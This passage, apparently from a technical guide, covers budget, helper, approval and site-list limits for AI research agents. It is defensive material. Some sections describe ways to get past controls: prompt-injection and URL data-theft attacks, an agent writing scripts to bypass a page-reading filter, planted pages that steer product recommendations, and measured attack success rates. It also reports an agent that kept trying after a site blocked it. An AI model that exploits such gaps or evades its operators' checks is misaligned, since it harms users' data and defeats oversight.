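| None | 1,111 | 16,665 |
| Three helpers per agent | 40 | 600 |
| Two levels of helpers | 111 | 1,665 |
| One level of helpers | 11 | 165 |
| 20 helpers in the whole run | 21 | 315 |
| 20 helpers running at once | Up to 1,111 | Up to 16,665 |
| Shared budget of 150 calls | Up to 1,111 | 150 |

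Removing the lowest level has such a large effect because 90% of the agents are there. A cap on how many helpers run at once slows spending and gives someone more time to notice it, but new helpers can keep starting as others finish. A shared budget limits the total number of calls, but the first few helpers may use it all, and starting the rest still uses tokens even if they can't search. A shared budget therefore works best with a cap on the total number of helpers.

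A cap on the number of helpers doesn't prevent a small group from running indefinitely. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, describe a case from late 2025 in which two agents in a four-agent research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000. Ye and Tan take the story from another source and give few details, but if it is accurate, only a limit on spending, time or repeated exchanges would have helped.

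### Settings in Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw

By default, current tools mostly limit how deeply helpers can be nested and how many can run at once. The figures below come from official documentation from September to November 2026.

| Tool | Levels of helpers | Helpers at once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3 by default | 20 per session by default |
| Codex | No setting listed | Adjustable, and Codex chooses the default |
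| OpenClaw | 5 by default (range 1–5) | 5 active helpers per agent by default |

Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* states that Claude Code has no limit on the total number of helpers in a session. Claude Code allows three levels of helpers, just enough for the 1,111-agent example. When 20 helpers are running, a request for another fails and returns an error message with an instruction not to retry, though new requests succeed once some helpers finish. The limit of 20 doesn't apply to sessions with "ultracode", a setting that has Claude plan a workflow for every substantial task.

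An operator can stop helpers from starting their own helpers by setting the depth to one. Claude Code also lets operators add a hook, a small program that runs before a tool call and can refuse it. A hook that counts requests to start a helper could cap the total at ten, for example, by refusing the eleventh. Each helper also has a turn limit, but the lead agent can resume a helper that has reached it, so the limit doesn't firmly cap the helper's work.

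Workflows have separate limits of 16 agents at once and 1,000 per run, according to Agentic AI's *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)*, an unofficial guide. Anthropic says Claude Code shows a warning, but doesn't pause the run, when a workflow schedules more than 25 agents or is projected to use more than 1.5 million tokens. Those thresholds work out to 60,000 tokens per agent, and at that rate a run could use 60 million tokens before it reached the 1,000-agent cap. Users can also choose a size guideline for workflows, which Anthropic describes as advice to the model, "not a cap".

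In May this year, OpenAI's *Subagents* listed a Codex setting for maximum depth, which limits the levels of helpers. The guide to Codex SDK, a toolkit for controlling Codex from other programs, gave the defaults as six open threads and one level of helpers. By September, OpenAI had renamed the thread setting and no longer listed one for depth. Anyone who relied on the depth setting may want to test whether Codex still applies it.

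OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* describes the highest depth limit of the three. If every agent starts five helpers for five levels, there are 3,906 agents, which would make 58,590 calls at 15 each. Another default allows eight runs at once, but it applies separately to each agent that starts helpers, so it doesn't limit the whole group. Setting the depth to one reduces the same example to six agents and 90 calls.

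### Dividing one budget among helpers

Ye and Tan compared eight agent toolkits and found that all could limit steps and running time, but none had a rule that kept the budgets of helpers within their parent's. Their proposal attaches a contract to every agent. It specifies the agent's input, output, permitted skills, resources, time limit, success criteria and the conditions that end the run. An agent that delegates writes a contract for each helper, and the budgets it hands out may not add up to more than its own. In symbols, if the parent has a budget *B* and helper *j* receives *b*ⱼ, then

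*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ ≤ *B*

for each resource separately, so unused searches can't pay for extra tokens.

Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10–15% of the budget for coordination and surprises. The parent can divide the rest equally, in proportion to expected difficulty, or in response to helpers' requests. When a helper finishes, its unused allowance returns to a shared pool.

For the boiler question, a lead agent with 100 calls might reserve 10 and divide the other 90 by the number of countries:

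| Helper | Countries | First allowance | Calls used | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 36 | 24 | Returns 12 |
| B | 3 | 27 | 35 | Receives 8 more |
| C | 3 | 27 | 27 | None |

After helper A finishes, the pool holds the 12 calls it didn't use plus the reserve of 10. Helper B has run out of calls because one country recently amended its law, so the lead agent gives it eight of those 22. The group finishes with 86 calls used and 14 left. Helper A could have started its own helpers, but it would have had to divide its 36 calls among them, so the total stays within 100 however many levels there are.

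The rule is exact for calls but not for tokens, since one long response can overrun a helper's allowance.

Ye and Tan's test of delegation shows how a group of agents could exceed its total budget even when the individual budgets fit within it. They ran 50 research topics through a fixed chain of three agents: a researcher with at most six web searches, an analyst and a report writer. The group had 100,000 tokens. Software checked the sum of the budgets handed out, which never exceeded the total. In one run, however, an agent with 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the harness stopped it. If the total had been fully allocated and the other two agents had used their full shares, the group would have used 116,000. A harness can avoid this by deducting any overrun from the allowances of agents that have not started.

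Report quality also varied less between runs with contracts, but much of that difference came from one disastrous run without them. No agent in the test chose how many helpers to start, so the rule remains untested in a large, growing group.

The paper's largest saving comes from a test with 70 programming problems, in which one agent wrote code and another reviewed it. With contracts, the pair was limited to 50,000 tokens and three rounds. Without them, it had six rounds and no token limit.

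| | Without contract | With contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Average rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The contracts reduced token use by 90%, but the pair solved about five fewer problems out of 70. That difference could be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real loss. The token cap itself probably caused little of the reduction, since the average run with a contract used only 7% of the cap. Agents with contracts also saw their remaining budget and had fewer rounds, and the test can't separate these effects. Without contracts, token use varied so widely that a few very long runs must account for much of the average.

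Two smaller tests involved single agents, so they provide no evidence about delegation. In 24 crisis-communication tasks, quality thresholds and a limit on rounds cut token use by 23% without a clear change in quality. One agent without those limits kept evaluating its draft and never submitted it. On 50 logic puzzles, agents with more reasoning effort and more time solved 86%, compared with 70% for agents told to hurry. All four tests used small Gemini 2.5 models that newer ones have since replaced.

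### Asking before helpers start

A shared budget limits the loss, but the user may still want to decide whether the question justifies a group of helpers. The lead agent should ask once for the whole group, because a separate prompt for each helper would soon cause approval fatigue. The request should state how many helpers the agent would start, what each would do, which model they would use and how much they might cost.

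For the boiler question, the request could read: "Start three helpers on Claude Sonnet 5 to check ten countries. They may make 90 searches and page reads between them, may not start other helpers, and may spend at most $3." A user could easily tell if a request listed too many helpers, such as 30, or if a cheaper model would do. The harness should enforce the figures the user approved, since otherwise the agent could get approval for three helpers and start ten.

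The request needs to state which model the helper will use, because defaults don't always determine it. In both Claude Code and Codex, a helper normally uses its parent's model, but the parent can choose another when it starts the helper. Claude Code has a setting that forces nearly all helpers to use one model. Codex has a default model for helpers, but an explicit choice overrides it.

The cost is harder to state in advance. Anthropic recommends trying a workflow on a small part of the task first. For a task covering ten countries, the lead agent could have one helper research a single country, then multiply that helper's cost by ten. Countries differ, so the request should give a maximum as well as this estimate.

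When workflows launched in Claude Code in May 2026, the tool showed what was about to run and asked for confirmation the first time one was triggered, according to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*. The current terminal prompt shows the planned phases and lets the user read the program before deciding. The desktop app adds a general caution about token use. Neither description mentions a cost estimate. Users can turn off the prompt for a saved workflow, but not for a program Claude has just written for the current task. In unattended runs the prompt never appears, and the ordinary permission rules determine whether the workflow may start.

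### Checks when work changes hands

Delegation can make an agent's own idea look like the user's instruction. Suppose a user asks only for a report on boiler rules, but the lead agent tells a helper, "Email these five ministries and ask for their dates." The helper has not seen the user's conversation with the lead agent, and the lead agent's message appears where a user's request normally would. As Anthropic points out, the task then looks fully authorised, both to the helper and to a checker that compares the helper's actions with the user's messages.

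Claude Code's auto mode therefore checks helpers at three points, which Anthropic describes in its documentation:

- **Before the helper starts,** the checker reads the task and can refuse it. At this point it can still see that the user never asked for any emails.
- **While the helper works,** its actions go through the same rules as the lead agent's. A more permissive mode in the helper's own settings has no effect.
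- **When the helper finishes,** the checker reviews everything it did. If something looks wrong, the checker adds a warning to the results, but the lead agent still receives them.

The last check looks for a helper that began with a harmless task but started doing something else after reading planted text. It can't undo an email the helper has already sent, and its warning helps only if the lead agent acts on it. Anthropic has not published separate error rates for the checks at handover, so the checker's 17% miss rate on overeager actions may not apply to them.

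Claude Code marks the instructions that a workflow sends to its helpers as text from a program, so in auto mode the checker doesn't count them as requests from the user. No message from one agent to another counts as the user's approval. A helper's report reaches the lead agent with a notice that any instructions or claims of approval in it have no authority from the user.

Limits can also be lost when the lead agent hands work to a helper. If a user types "use official sources only" into the conversation, a new helper receives that rule only if the lead agent repeats it. Most Claude Code helpers load the project's standing instruction files, but the built-in exploring and planning helpers do not. Anthropic advises restating any rule that must reach a helper. A deny rule is safer because the harness applies it to helpers too.

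Codex passes the parent's sandbox and current permission settings to its helpers. If a helper's action needs approval, the request appears in the main thread with a label showing its source. In an unattended run, the action fails and the parent receives the error.

### When approval is worth the wait

Waiting for approval can cancel the main benefit of helpers, which is speed. According to Anthropic's best figure, a group of agents can finish in six minutes the research that takes a single agent an hour. If the user takes 54 minutes to answer the request, the group finishes no sooner than a single agent would have.

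Asking is worthwhile when the expected saving exceeds the cost of the delay:

*pS* > *D*,

where *p* is the chance that the user would reject or reduce the plan, *S* is the amount that would save, and *D* is the cost of the interruption and the wait. If *p* is 5% and the delay costs $2, the possible saving has to exceed $40. Three helpers with an enforced limit of $3 could never save that much, so they should start without asking. A plan for 100 helpers at $1 each has an expected saving of up to $5 and deserves a prompt. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why an enforced budget makes most approval requests unnecessary.

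The calculation changes without such a budget, because *S* could be thousands of dollars and even a small chance of preventing that loss would justify a long wait. The calculation also covers only money, so a helper that will sign in to a site or contact someone still needs the approval the lead agent would need for the same action.

An operator could let the lead agent start up to four helpers on its own and require approval for more. Four is the top of Anthropic's range for a comparison task. If nobody answers a request overnight, the lead agent can continue with four helpers and list any countries they did not reach.

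## Restricting which sites an agent may visit

A cap on calls limits how much a group of agents reads, but not which sites it reads. Three agents sharing 90 calls could use them all on sites that nobody has checked. An allow-list restricts agents to the sites it names, while a block-list permits every site except those it names.

Operators use lists of allowed or blocked sites to keep out poor sources, avoid prompt injection (text planted in a page to manipulate an agent that reads it), and stop private data from leaking through requests to outside sites. A list that serves one purpose can fail at another. Blocking a hundred low-quality sites improves the sources but does little to stop someone trying to steal data, who can register a new site in minutes.

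### What a list does to a search and to a page read

Suppose the boiler agent has an allow-list with one entry, ministry.example, the site of an imaginary energy ministry. A search then returns results from that site only. If the agent tries to open a page elsewhere, the tool refuses with an error, which is url_not_allowed in Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*. The agent can report that error, but it doesn't see which results the search left out, so it may wrongly conclude from a filtered search that a country has no rule.

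The same entry can also mean different things in different settings:

| Setting | What "ministry.example" covers | Lists available |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, filters on search and page reading | The site and all its subdomains | Allowed or blocked, not both |
| Anthropic, network rule for hosted agents | That exact host | Allowed only |
| OpenAI, filter on web search | The site and all its subdomains | Up to 100 allowed or 100 blocked |

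If an operator allows ministry.example, the filters in Anthropic's *Server tools* also allow its subdomains, which are parts of the site with their own prefix, such as laws.ministry.example. Under the network rule in Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*, the operator must list each subdomain, even www.ministry.example, or add the pattern \*.ministry.example, which covers every subdomain but not ministry.example itself. The tool filters reject that pattern as invalid, so an operator can't simply copy a list from one setting to the other.

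An entry can include a path, such as ministry.example/heating, to limit a search to part of a site. But an entry with a path never matches when the agent opens a page. On an allow-list, it stops the agent from opening the pages its search found. On a block-list, it doesn't stop the agent from opening any page, and no error reveals the mistake.

Anthropic rejects a request that contains both a list of allowed sites and a list of blocked sites. OpenAI describes the two lists as alternatives, although its sample code sets both at once. For agents built on the Agents API, OpenAI's *Web search* lists a setting for allowed sites but none for blocked sites.

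Block-lists may also fail to keep out every listed site. In the forum thread *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a developer reports that blocked sites appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests (6%) of OpenAI's search. This is one user's experience with a small model, GPT-5.4 mini. Other operators can run the same check because OpenAI's service can return every address the model consulted, including those it did not cite.

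Redirects create another gap. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that checking only the first address isn't enough, because a link to a permitted site can forward the agent to a different one. A harness that fetches pages itself should check each address in the chain before requesting it.

### A filter on one tool and a rule for the whole network

An agent that can run code can get around a filter on its page-reading tool by writing a short program that downloads pages from sites outside the allowed list without using the tool. The scripts that spent $453 through stray keys bypassed Codex's request log in much the same way. A network rule prevents this by checking all traffic from the sandbox, whichever program sends it.

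However, some of the agent's tools may run outside the sandbox, where the network rule doesn't reach them. The gap differs between products:

| Product and list | What the list covers | What needs a separate setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, sandbox domains | Shell commands and the programs they start | Search and page reading |
| Cowork, an agent in Anthropic's desktop app | Shell commands and page reading | Search |
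| Codex on the user's computer, network proxy | Commands and the programs they start | Built-in search |
| Anthropic's hosted agents, limited networking | Code in the sandbox, search and page reading | Connected outside tools |

Anthropic says that the allowed domains in Claude Code's sandbox do not limit its page-reading tool. An operator who writes only that list leaves the tool free to open any site its own rules allow.

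Anthropic appears to have closed this gap in its hosted agents recently. *Claude Managed Agents Environments*, a user's notes by dsebastien on earlier documentation, records that the network rule did not then apply to search or page reading. It now does, so searches may return nothing if an operator's list covers only the sites the agent's code needs. Code in the sandbox can also reach any site added for reading, and can send data there as well as fetch it.

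The network rule removes results from unlisted sites after a search has run, while the search tool's own filter limits the search itself to the listed sites. With only the network rule, a search whose top results are all news articles could return nothing, even if the ministry has a relevant page further down. Anthropic therefore suggests entering the sites in both places.

Allowing a broad site such as GitHub weakens a network rule. GitHub hosts files for millions of people, so an agent that can reach it may be able to send data to a stranger's account there, as Anthropic warns in its guide to Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic adds that the sandbox's built-in proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic and relies on the site name that a program supplies, which a hostile program may be able to exploit. Both Anthropic's and OpenAI's ready-made lists for installing software include GitHub, but a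 research agent that installs nothing doesn't need those lists.

The sandbox also has to be running. If Claude Code cannot start the sandbox, by default it shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed. An operator can change a setting to make this a hard failure, which is much safer for an unattended run.

OpenAI's cloud version of Codex has no internet access by default while the agent works. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a user can permit particular sites and limit requests to the types meant for reading. The limit on request types stops the agent from submitting most forms, but a request to read a page can still carry data in its address and, on some sites, change something.

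Anthropic says such rules are necessary because "model behavior is not a security control." Its examples include an agent that tries another way in after a site blocks it, as one reportedly did at the Australian Medicare portal.

### Data that leaves in an address

When an agent opens a page, it sends the full URL to the site, which usually records it. An attacker can plant text in a page to try to make the agent request a URL with private information added, such as the user's email address or the title of a confidential file. The information is stolen once the request arrives, and the agent's report may look normal.

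Anthropic's page-reading tool opens only addresses that are already in the conversation, whether from the user's messages, the developer's own tools, or earlier searches and page reads. The boiler agent can open a ministry page that a search returned, but it can't guess a similar address for next year's rules and try it. The restriction prevents the agent from making up an address that contains private data and opening it.

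Willison (2025) had hoped for a stricter rule that let the agent visit only addresses supplied by the user. Because the existing rule also allows addresses from earlier results, a hostile page can add its own. Anthropic acknowledges that some risk remains, and suggests using an allow-list or turning the tool off if data theft is a concern.

OpenAI instead checks whether an address was already public. An independent crawler, with no access to users' conversations, builds an index of addresses on the open web. If the exact address is in the index, the agent may open it automatically. Otherwise, the software directs the agent to another site or asks the user for permission. The index is very unlikely to contain an address that includes one user's private details, but it is also very unlikely to contain a page published within the past hour. OpenAI's deep research product applies the same check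 to searches as well as page visits, because a search query can also reveal what the agent has read.

A much blunter option is to cut off live sites. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a setting that limits ChatGPT's browsing to saved copies of pages and disables deep research. Search results may be missing or out of date, so a boiler ban postponed last week might still appear to be in force. The setting doesn't affect Codex's network access, and hostile text in a saved page can still distort an answer.

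Access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out are a dangerous combination, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". A web research agent always reads text from strangers, so the simplest protection is often to keep private files away from it. A question about boiler rules, for example, doesn't require any. If the job does need confidential files, a closed list of permitted sites is much easier to justify.

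### How often hostile text works

How often hostile text succeeds depends heavily on the model. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on July 17, 2026. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft or financial fraud. Anthropic published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default.

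| Agent | With an automatic checker | With permission checks off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The 5.83% corresponds to 42 successes in 720 attempts. The 0.09% would be two successes in 2,160, if the average covers the same three Claude models with 720 attempts each. Those models resisted nearly every attack without auto mode, so auto mode had almost no room to improve the result. Switching OpenAI's product from full access to auto-review cut the success rate by about 69%, which is the clearest evidence in this test that a checker helps.

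Zero successes in 720 attempts is less conclusive than it looks, because the ten attempts at each scenario are not independent. Counting each scenario once gives zero in 72, which is still compatible with attacks succeeding at least occasionally in about 4% of similar scenarios. The attacks were also fixed in advance. The testers had optimised them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so all the models faced them for the first time. A real attacker can keep adjusting an attack until it works on the current model.

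Anthropic paid for the test and sells the product that did best, although it did not see the scenarios beforehand. Trajectory Labs connected both products to its own browser software to treat them alike. This left out the safeguards built into Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions, and one company's safeguards may be better than the other's. OpenAI had also released a new version of auto-review by the time the results came out. The two companies' models ran at different effort settings, with GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest.

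Willison called Anthropic's claims big and said he would love to believe them. Later that month, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that Rehberger says works 80% of the time. One successful attack doesn't establish how often ordinary users would encounter one, but it does show that the zero doesn't mean auto mode is immune.

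None of the published comparisons included a site list, so they don't measure how much one would add. A list works earlier, by reducing the number of hostile pages the agent opens. If each hostile page carried an attack as effective as those on Codex, and the attacks succeeded independently, an agent that opened ten pages would have about a 45% chance of following at least one attack, compared with about 11% if it opened two.

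### Pages that mislead without giving orders

Text can also manipulate a report without instructing the agent to do anything forbidden. *EcoGEO* (Ye, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a set of linked pages could persuade research agents to recommend products that did not exist. The pages looked like reviews, news, forum posts and other sources, but all promoted the same product. The team kept them off the public web and inserted them among real search results.

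On one set of 64 shopping questions, an agent running GPT-5.1 recommended the invented product 35.9% of the time when a single page described it and 67.2% of the time with the linked pages. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose less, from 40.6% to 56.2%.

The team then changed how many searches and page reads the GPT-5.1 agent could make.

| Maximum searches and page reads | Recommended the product, 64 questions | Recommended the product, 121 other questions |
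|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 51.6% | 55.4% |
| 5 and 5 | 67.2% | 71.9% |
| 7 and 7 | 68.8% | 76.9% |

A larger budget gave the agent more calls for checking facts, but also more opportunities to find planted pages that agreed with one another because the same team had written them. On the 64 questions, the share of runs in which the agent followed a link from one planted page to another rose from 1.6% at the smallest budget to 34.4% at the largest.

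Most of the increase in recommendations came between three and five calls of each kind. The later rise from 67.2% to 68.8% amounts to one question out of 64, and Ye and colleagues did not repeat the runs to measure chance variation. They also guaranteed that planted pages appeared in the results, so a larger budget automatically brought more exposure to them. On the open web, a manipulator would first have to get the pages into the search results. The budget test left out the single-page version, so it can't show whether linked pages gain more from a large budget than an ordinary advertisement would.

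The result still matters for choosing limits, because an approval gate wouldn't catch this problem. The agent only reads public pages and writes the recommendation the user asked for. An allow-list of established reviewers would exclude the invented sites. Without an allow-list, an operator can require sources with separate owners and separate evidence, since five pages that repeat one manufacturer's claims amount to one source.

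### What a closed list costs

The main drawback of a closed list is that nobody can name every useful source before the research starts. The boiler agent learned of one government's postponement from a news overview. An agent limited to ministry sites might find the original law, which still shows the old date, and report that date with an official citation.

A closed list can also bias a report. Government sites are good sources for what a law requires, but they may give little space to complaints from installers or tenants. That hardly matters for a table of dates, but it would badly skew a report on whether the bans are working, and readers might not notice because every citation would look authoritative.

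Suppose the agent tries to open pages on 15 sites. Ten are government sites that the operator expected. The others belong to a news outlet, a law firm, an industry association, a city council and a boiler seller.

| Approach | Sites the agent can open | Requests to the user | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list of the ten government sites | 10 | 0 | It misses the postponement and the city's own rules |
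| Open search with the seller blocked | 14 | 0 | An unfamiliar site may contain hostile or slanted text |
| Approval for each site outside the list | Up to 15 | 5 | The user has to judge a site mostly by its name |

If the operator hadn't listed the ten government sites in advance, the last approach would lead to 15 requests. OpenAI warns that strict lists can train people to click through warnings, which is another cause of approval fatigue. In an older version of its documentation, Anthropic also warns that a domain name can contain letters from another alphabet that look identical to the expected ones. Software that compares the characters won't confuse such a name with the real one on an allow-list, but a person approving it probably will.

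When an agent is researching a public question and has no access to private files, it is usually best to let it search the open web with some sites blocked. The risk is a bad source, which a reader can check, and limiting the agent to a closed list of approved sites would exclude too many useful ones. An agent with access to client files should be limited to a closed list, enforced on the network as well as in its tools, even though its report will be less complete.

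Anthropic's search and page-reading tools have separate filters, so an operator can leave search open and restrict only which pages the agent may read in full. The boiler agent could then see a headline about the postponement and look for the amended law on the ministry's site. It could also collect the addresses it couldn't open and ask about all of them in one request. The search extracts may still contain hostile text, so the protections for private data are still needed.

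### What site owners allow

Site owners set their own limits on agents. The oldest is robots.txt, a plain text file that names automated visitors and lists the pages they should avoid. It began as an informal convention in 1994 and became a published internet standard in 2022. Under the standard, these rules are not a form of access authorisation. They are written limits, and site owners use logins, request quotas and outright blocking when they want to enforce limits.

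Site owners and AI companies disagree about whether an agent acting for a user must follow rules written for crawlers, the programs that collect pages in bulk. In August 2025, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawler as an ordinary browser to reach sites that had excluded it. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had misidentified some of the traffic, and that an assistant fetching a page to answer a user's question is not a crawler. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over a browser agent that shops for users. Amazon objected that the agent did not identify itself, while Perplexity argued that a user's agent should have the same rights as the user.

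Perplexity's argument is reasonable for a single page that the user could have opened by hand, but weaker for agents that work at a scale no person could match, as they did on the Education Department's website. Site owners may also depend on income from advertisements or subscriptions, which an agent's visit doesn't provide even if it puts little load on the server. Some communities object to automated participants altogether, as DN42's members did when they banned agents.

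Respecting a site owner's restrictions can inconvenience users. OpenAI scans websites for its search index and uses the results to decide which links in ChatGPT need the user's approval. If the owner opts a site out of indexing, ChatGPT prompts the user to confirm every link to it.

An operator can enforce robots.txt by having the harness read the file before the agent's first visit to a site and refuse any page it excludes. The harness should also identify the agent honestly and cap requests to each site across all runs. Even with these checks, a site's terms of use may prohibit agents, and Anthropic warns that an agent can violate those terms on the user's behalf. If a ministry's site excludes automated visitors, the boiler report can give the address for the user to open.

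## A written set of limits, clause by clause

Anthropic's Cookbook, a public collection of sample code, includes prompts for research agents. The prompts combine stop conditions with limits on tool calls, sources and helpers in one set of instructions. LangChain and OpenAI have published similar wording, and all three sets have gaps that an operator can avoid when writing a policy.

### How published prompts word their limits

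Anthropic's prompt for helper agents requires each helper to stay under 20 tool calls and about 100 sources. The helper should stop gathering at around 15 calls, which leaves a few to spare. The early stopping point for sources is also 100, so they have no such margin.

LangChain's *Build a deep research agent* includes sample prompts for a lead agent and its helpers. The lead agent's limits are in instructions.md, which the software loads at the start of every run. Codex and Claude Code load similar files, AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, the sample "retrieval budget" has no maximum. The agent starts with one broad search and may search again only for listed reasons, such as a missing date or a document it has to read.

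| Wording | Number | Exception | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for helpers | Under 20 tool calls, about 100 sources | None | The helper "will be terminated" |
| Anthropic, for the lead agent | At most 20 helpers | "Unless strictly necessary" | None, only advice to merge similar tasks |
| LangChain, for helpers | 2–3 searches for a simple question, up to 5 for a complex one | None | The helper stops searching |
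| LangChain, for the lead agent | 3 helpers at once, 3 rounds | The limit on rounds applies only if sources are still inadequate | The lead agent stops delegating |
| OpenAI, for searches | One search to begin with | Five reasons to search again | The agent answers from what it has |

Anthropic's lead agent may create more than 20 helpers when strictly necessary, but the agent itself decides when that is the case. This weakens the limit considerably, because an agent about to create a 21st helper has presumably already concluded that it needs one.

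Software outside the prompt has to carry out the threat of termination, so a developer who copies only the text gets the warning without the enforcement. LangChain's sample code inserts the limits on helpers and rounds into the prompt but doesn't count how many of each the agent uses. A reply in the forum thread *How to cap tool and sub-agent calls in DeepAgents?* recommends adding counters for tool calls and sub-agent calls, and a limit on the total steps in a run.

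Both companies also rely on written instructions where removing a tool would be more reliable, since an agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have. LangChain instructs the lead agent never to do research itself, yet the sample code gives it the search tool. Anthropic tells helpers never to use a source-rating tool that is broken.

Some of Anthropic's numbers also contradict each other. One instruction allows fewer than five calls for a simple task, while another sets a minimum of five. A very difficult task may take up to 15 calls under the first instruction, but the recommended maximum under the second is ten. A helper looking up a tax deadline can't follow both, and an operator reading the log can't tell whether four calls broke the rules.

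None of the wording limits how many calls or searches the helpers can make in total. Twenty of Anthropic's helpers making 19 calls each would make 380 calls. If LangChain ran three helpers in each of three rounds, and each helper made five searches, they would make 45 searches.

### A policy for one literature review

Suppose an operator wants an agent to review published trials on whether melatonin helps people over 65 fall asleep faster. The policy below would go into the agent's standing instructions, with matching settings in the harness. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has tested them on this question.

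> 1. **Searches.** Make at most 20 searches. Retry a failed search once. After the 20th, write the report from what you have.
> 2. **Page reads.** Open at most 30 pages or files. The harness cuts each one at 10,000 tokens and marks the cut. After the 30th, write the report.
> 3. **Helpers.** Work alone unless the user approves a helper. You may ask once, for at most two helpers. State each one's task and its share of your remaining searches, page reads and money. Helpers may not start others. If the user refuses or does not answer within 15 minutes, continue alone.
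> 4. **Sites.** Open pages only on PubMed, PubMed Central, the Cochrane Library, and the US and World Health Organization trial registries. To request another site, give its address and the study you need from it, then continue with other work. If the user refuses a site, do not look for another way into it.
> 5. **Stopping.** After each search, record whether it added a relevant trial, result or correction to your notes. After five searches in a row that added nothing, stop searching.
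> 6. **Money.** The run may cost at most $4. At $3.25, the harness blocks everything except writing the report.
> 7. **Closing report.** Before you write, search once for retractions of the trials your conclusion depends on. Always finish with a report that gives your answer, the reason you stopped, any refused requests, and anything you could not check.
> 8. **Priority.** If clauses conflict, clauses 1–4 and 6 come before clause 7, and clause 7 comes before clause 5.

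Each clause replaces a vaguer instruction that an operator might be tempted to write.

| Clause | Vague version | What it leaves open | Who enforces the precise version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | "Don't search too much" | The number | The harness |
| Page reads | "Read the key papers" | How many, and how much of each | The harness |
| Helpers | "Use helpers if needed" | Who decides, and how many | The user decides and the harness blocks the rest |
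| Sites | "Use reputable sources" | Which sites, and who can add one | The harness, in the tools and on the network |
| Stopping | "Stop when returns diminish" | How many poor searches are enough | The agent judges each search and the harness counts |
| Money | "Keep costs low" | The amount, and whether helpers are included | The harness, with a provider's cap as a backup |
| Closing report | "Summarise your findings" | Why the run ended and what is missing | The harness checks that each part is there, and a reader checks the content |

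The money clause reserves money for writing the report. In a July 2026 sample for its hosted agents, Anthropic shows how to cap the cost of a single session, measured at list prices. The session pauses when it reaches the cap, and the operator can then raise, lower or remove the cap. If the provider's cap is $4 and the harness ends the research at $3.25, the agent has 75 cents left for writing. One long response could still use part of that reserve.

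The harness has to apply all these limits to helpers as well, since some helpers never load the file that contains them.

### What counts towards each limit

Two people reading "at most 20 searches" could count the same run differently. One might leave out a search that timed out, and the other might count three queries in one tool call as a single search. The harness needs a rule for each case before the first run.

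| Event | Searches (limit 20) | Page reads (limit 30) | Searches in a row that added nothing (limit 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search returns only known or irrelevant studies | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| A search fails with an error | +1 | 0 | No change |
| The agent or harness retries a failed search | +1 | 0 | Depends on the result |
| One tool call contains three queries | +3 | 0 | The agent judges each query |
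| A page fails to load | 0 | +1 | No change |
| The agent opens the same page again | 0 | +1 | No change |
| The harness refuses an unlisted site | 0 | 0 | No change |
| A helper searches | +1 | 0 | Counts in that helper's own series |

Every search that adds something resets the last count to zero. The money limit covers all of these events, including the tokens helpers use and the cost of any automatic checker.

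Failed searches count towards the 20 because an agent could otherwise retry a broken service indefinitely. They don't count towards the five, since an outage would then wrongly suggest that there were no more trials to find. The limit on retries deals with outages. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* includes similar sample wording, with a blank for the maximum number of retries and an instruction to return a clear failure if a required result is still missing.

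A single call can also use both the search budget and the page-read budget. In LangChain's sample, the search tool downloads the full page behind each result and returns one result per search by default. If a developer raises that to five, a helper that stays within its limit of five searches can read 25 full pages, and the sample sets no maximum page length. Under the policy for the melatonin review, the harness would count each five-result call as one search and five page reads.

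A helper's calls count against the total for the whole run, as with the shared budgets for groups of helpers. If the user approves a helper with a limit of six searches after the lead agent has made eight, the lead agent has six left.

### A simulated run

The invented run below follows the melatonin policy. The numbers are running totals.

| What happens | Searches | Page reads | In a row with nothing new | Spent |
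|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finds two reviews and seven trials, and opens nine pages | 6 | 9 | 0 | $0.70 |
| A search times out | 7 | 9 | 0 | $0.75 |
| The retry works and finds a trial on a publisher's site that is not on the list. The harness refuses the page, and the agent requests the site | 8 | 9 | 0 | $0.90 |
| The user approves the site for this run, and the agent reads the trial | 8 | 10 | 0 | $1.00 |
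| The agent asks for a helper to look for trials published in Chinese. The user refuses | 8 | 10 | 0 | $1.05 |
| Three searches each find another trial, and the agent reads six pages | 11 | 16 | 0 | $1.70 |
| Five searches find nothing new, though the agent opens two pages to make sure | 16 | 18 | 5 | $2.30 |
| The agent searches for retractions and finds none | 17 | 18 | – | $2.45 |
| The agent writes its report | 17 | 18 | – | $2.90 |

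The run ended with three searches, 12 page reads and $1.10 unused. The policy sets maximums, so the agent has no reason to use up what is left. The end of the report might read:

> I stopped because five searches in a row added nothing. I did not search Chinese-language databases, because you refused the helper I requested for them. I could read only the abstracts of two of the trials. I found no retraction notices for the trials my conclusion depends on.

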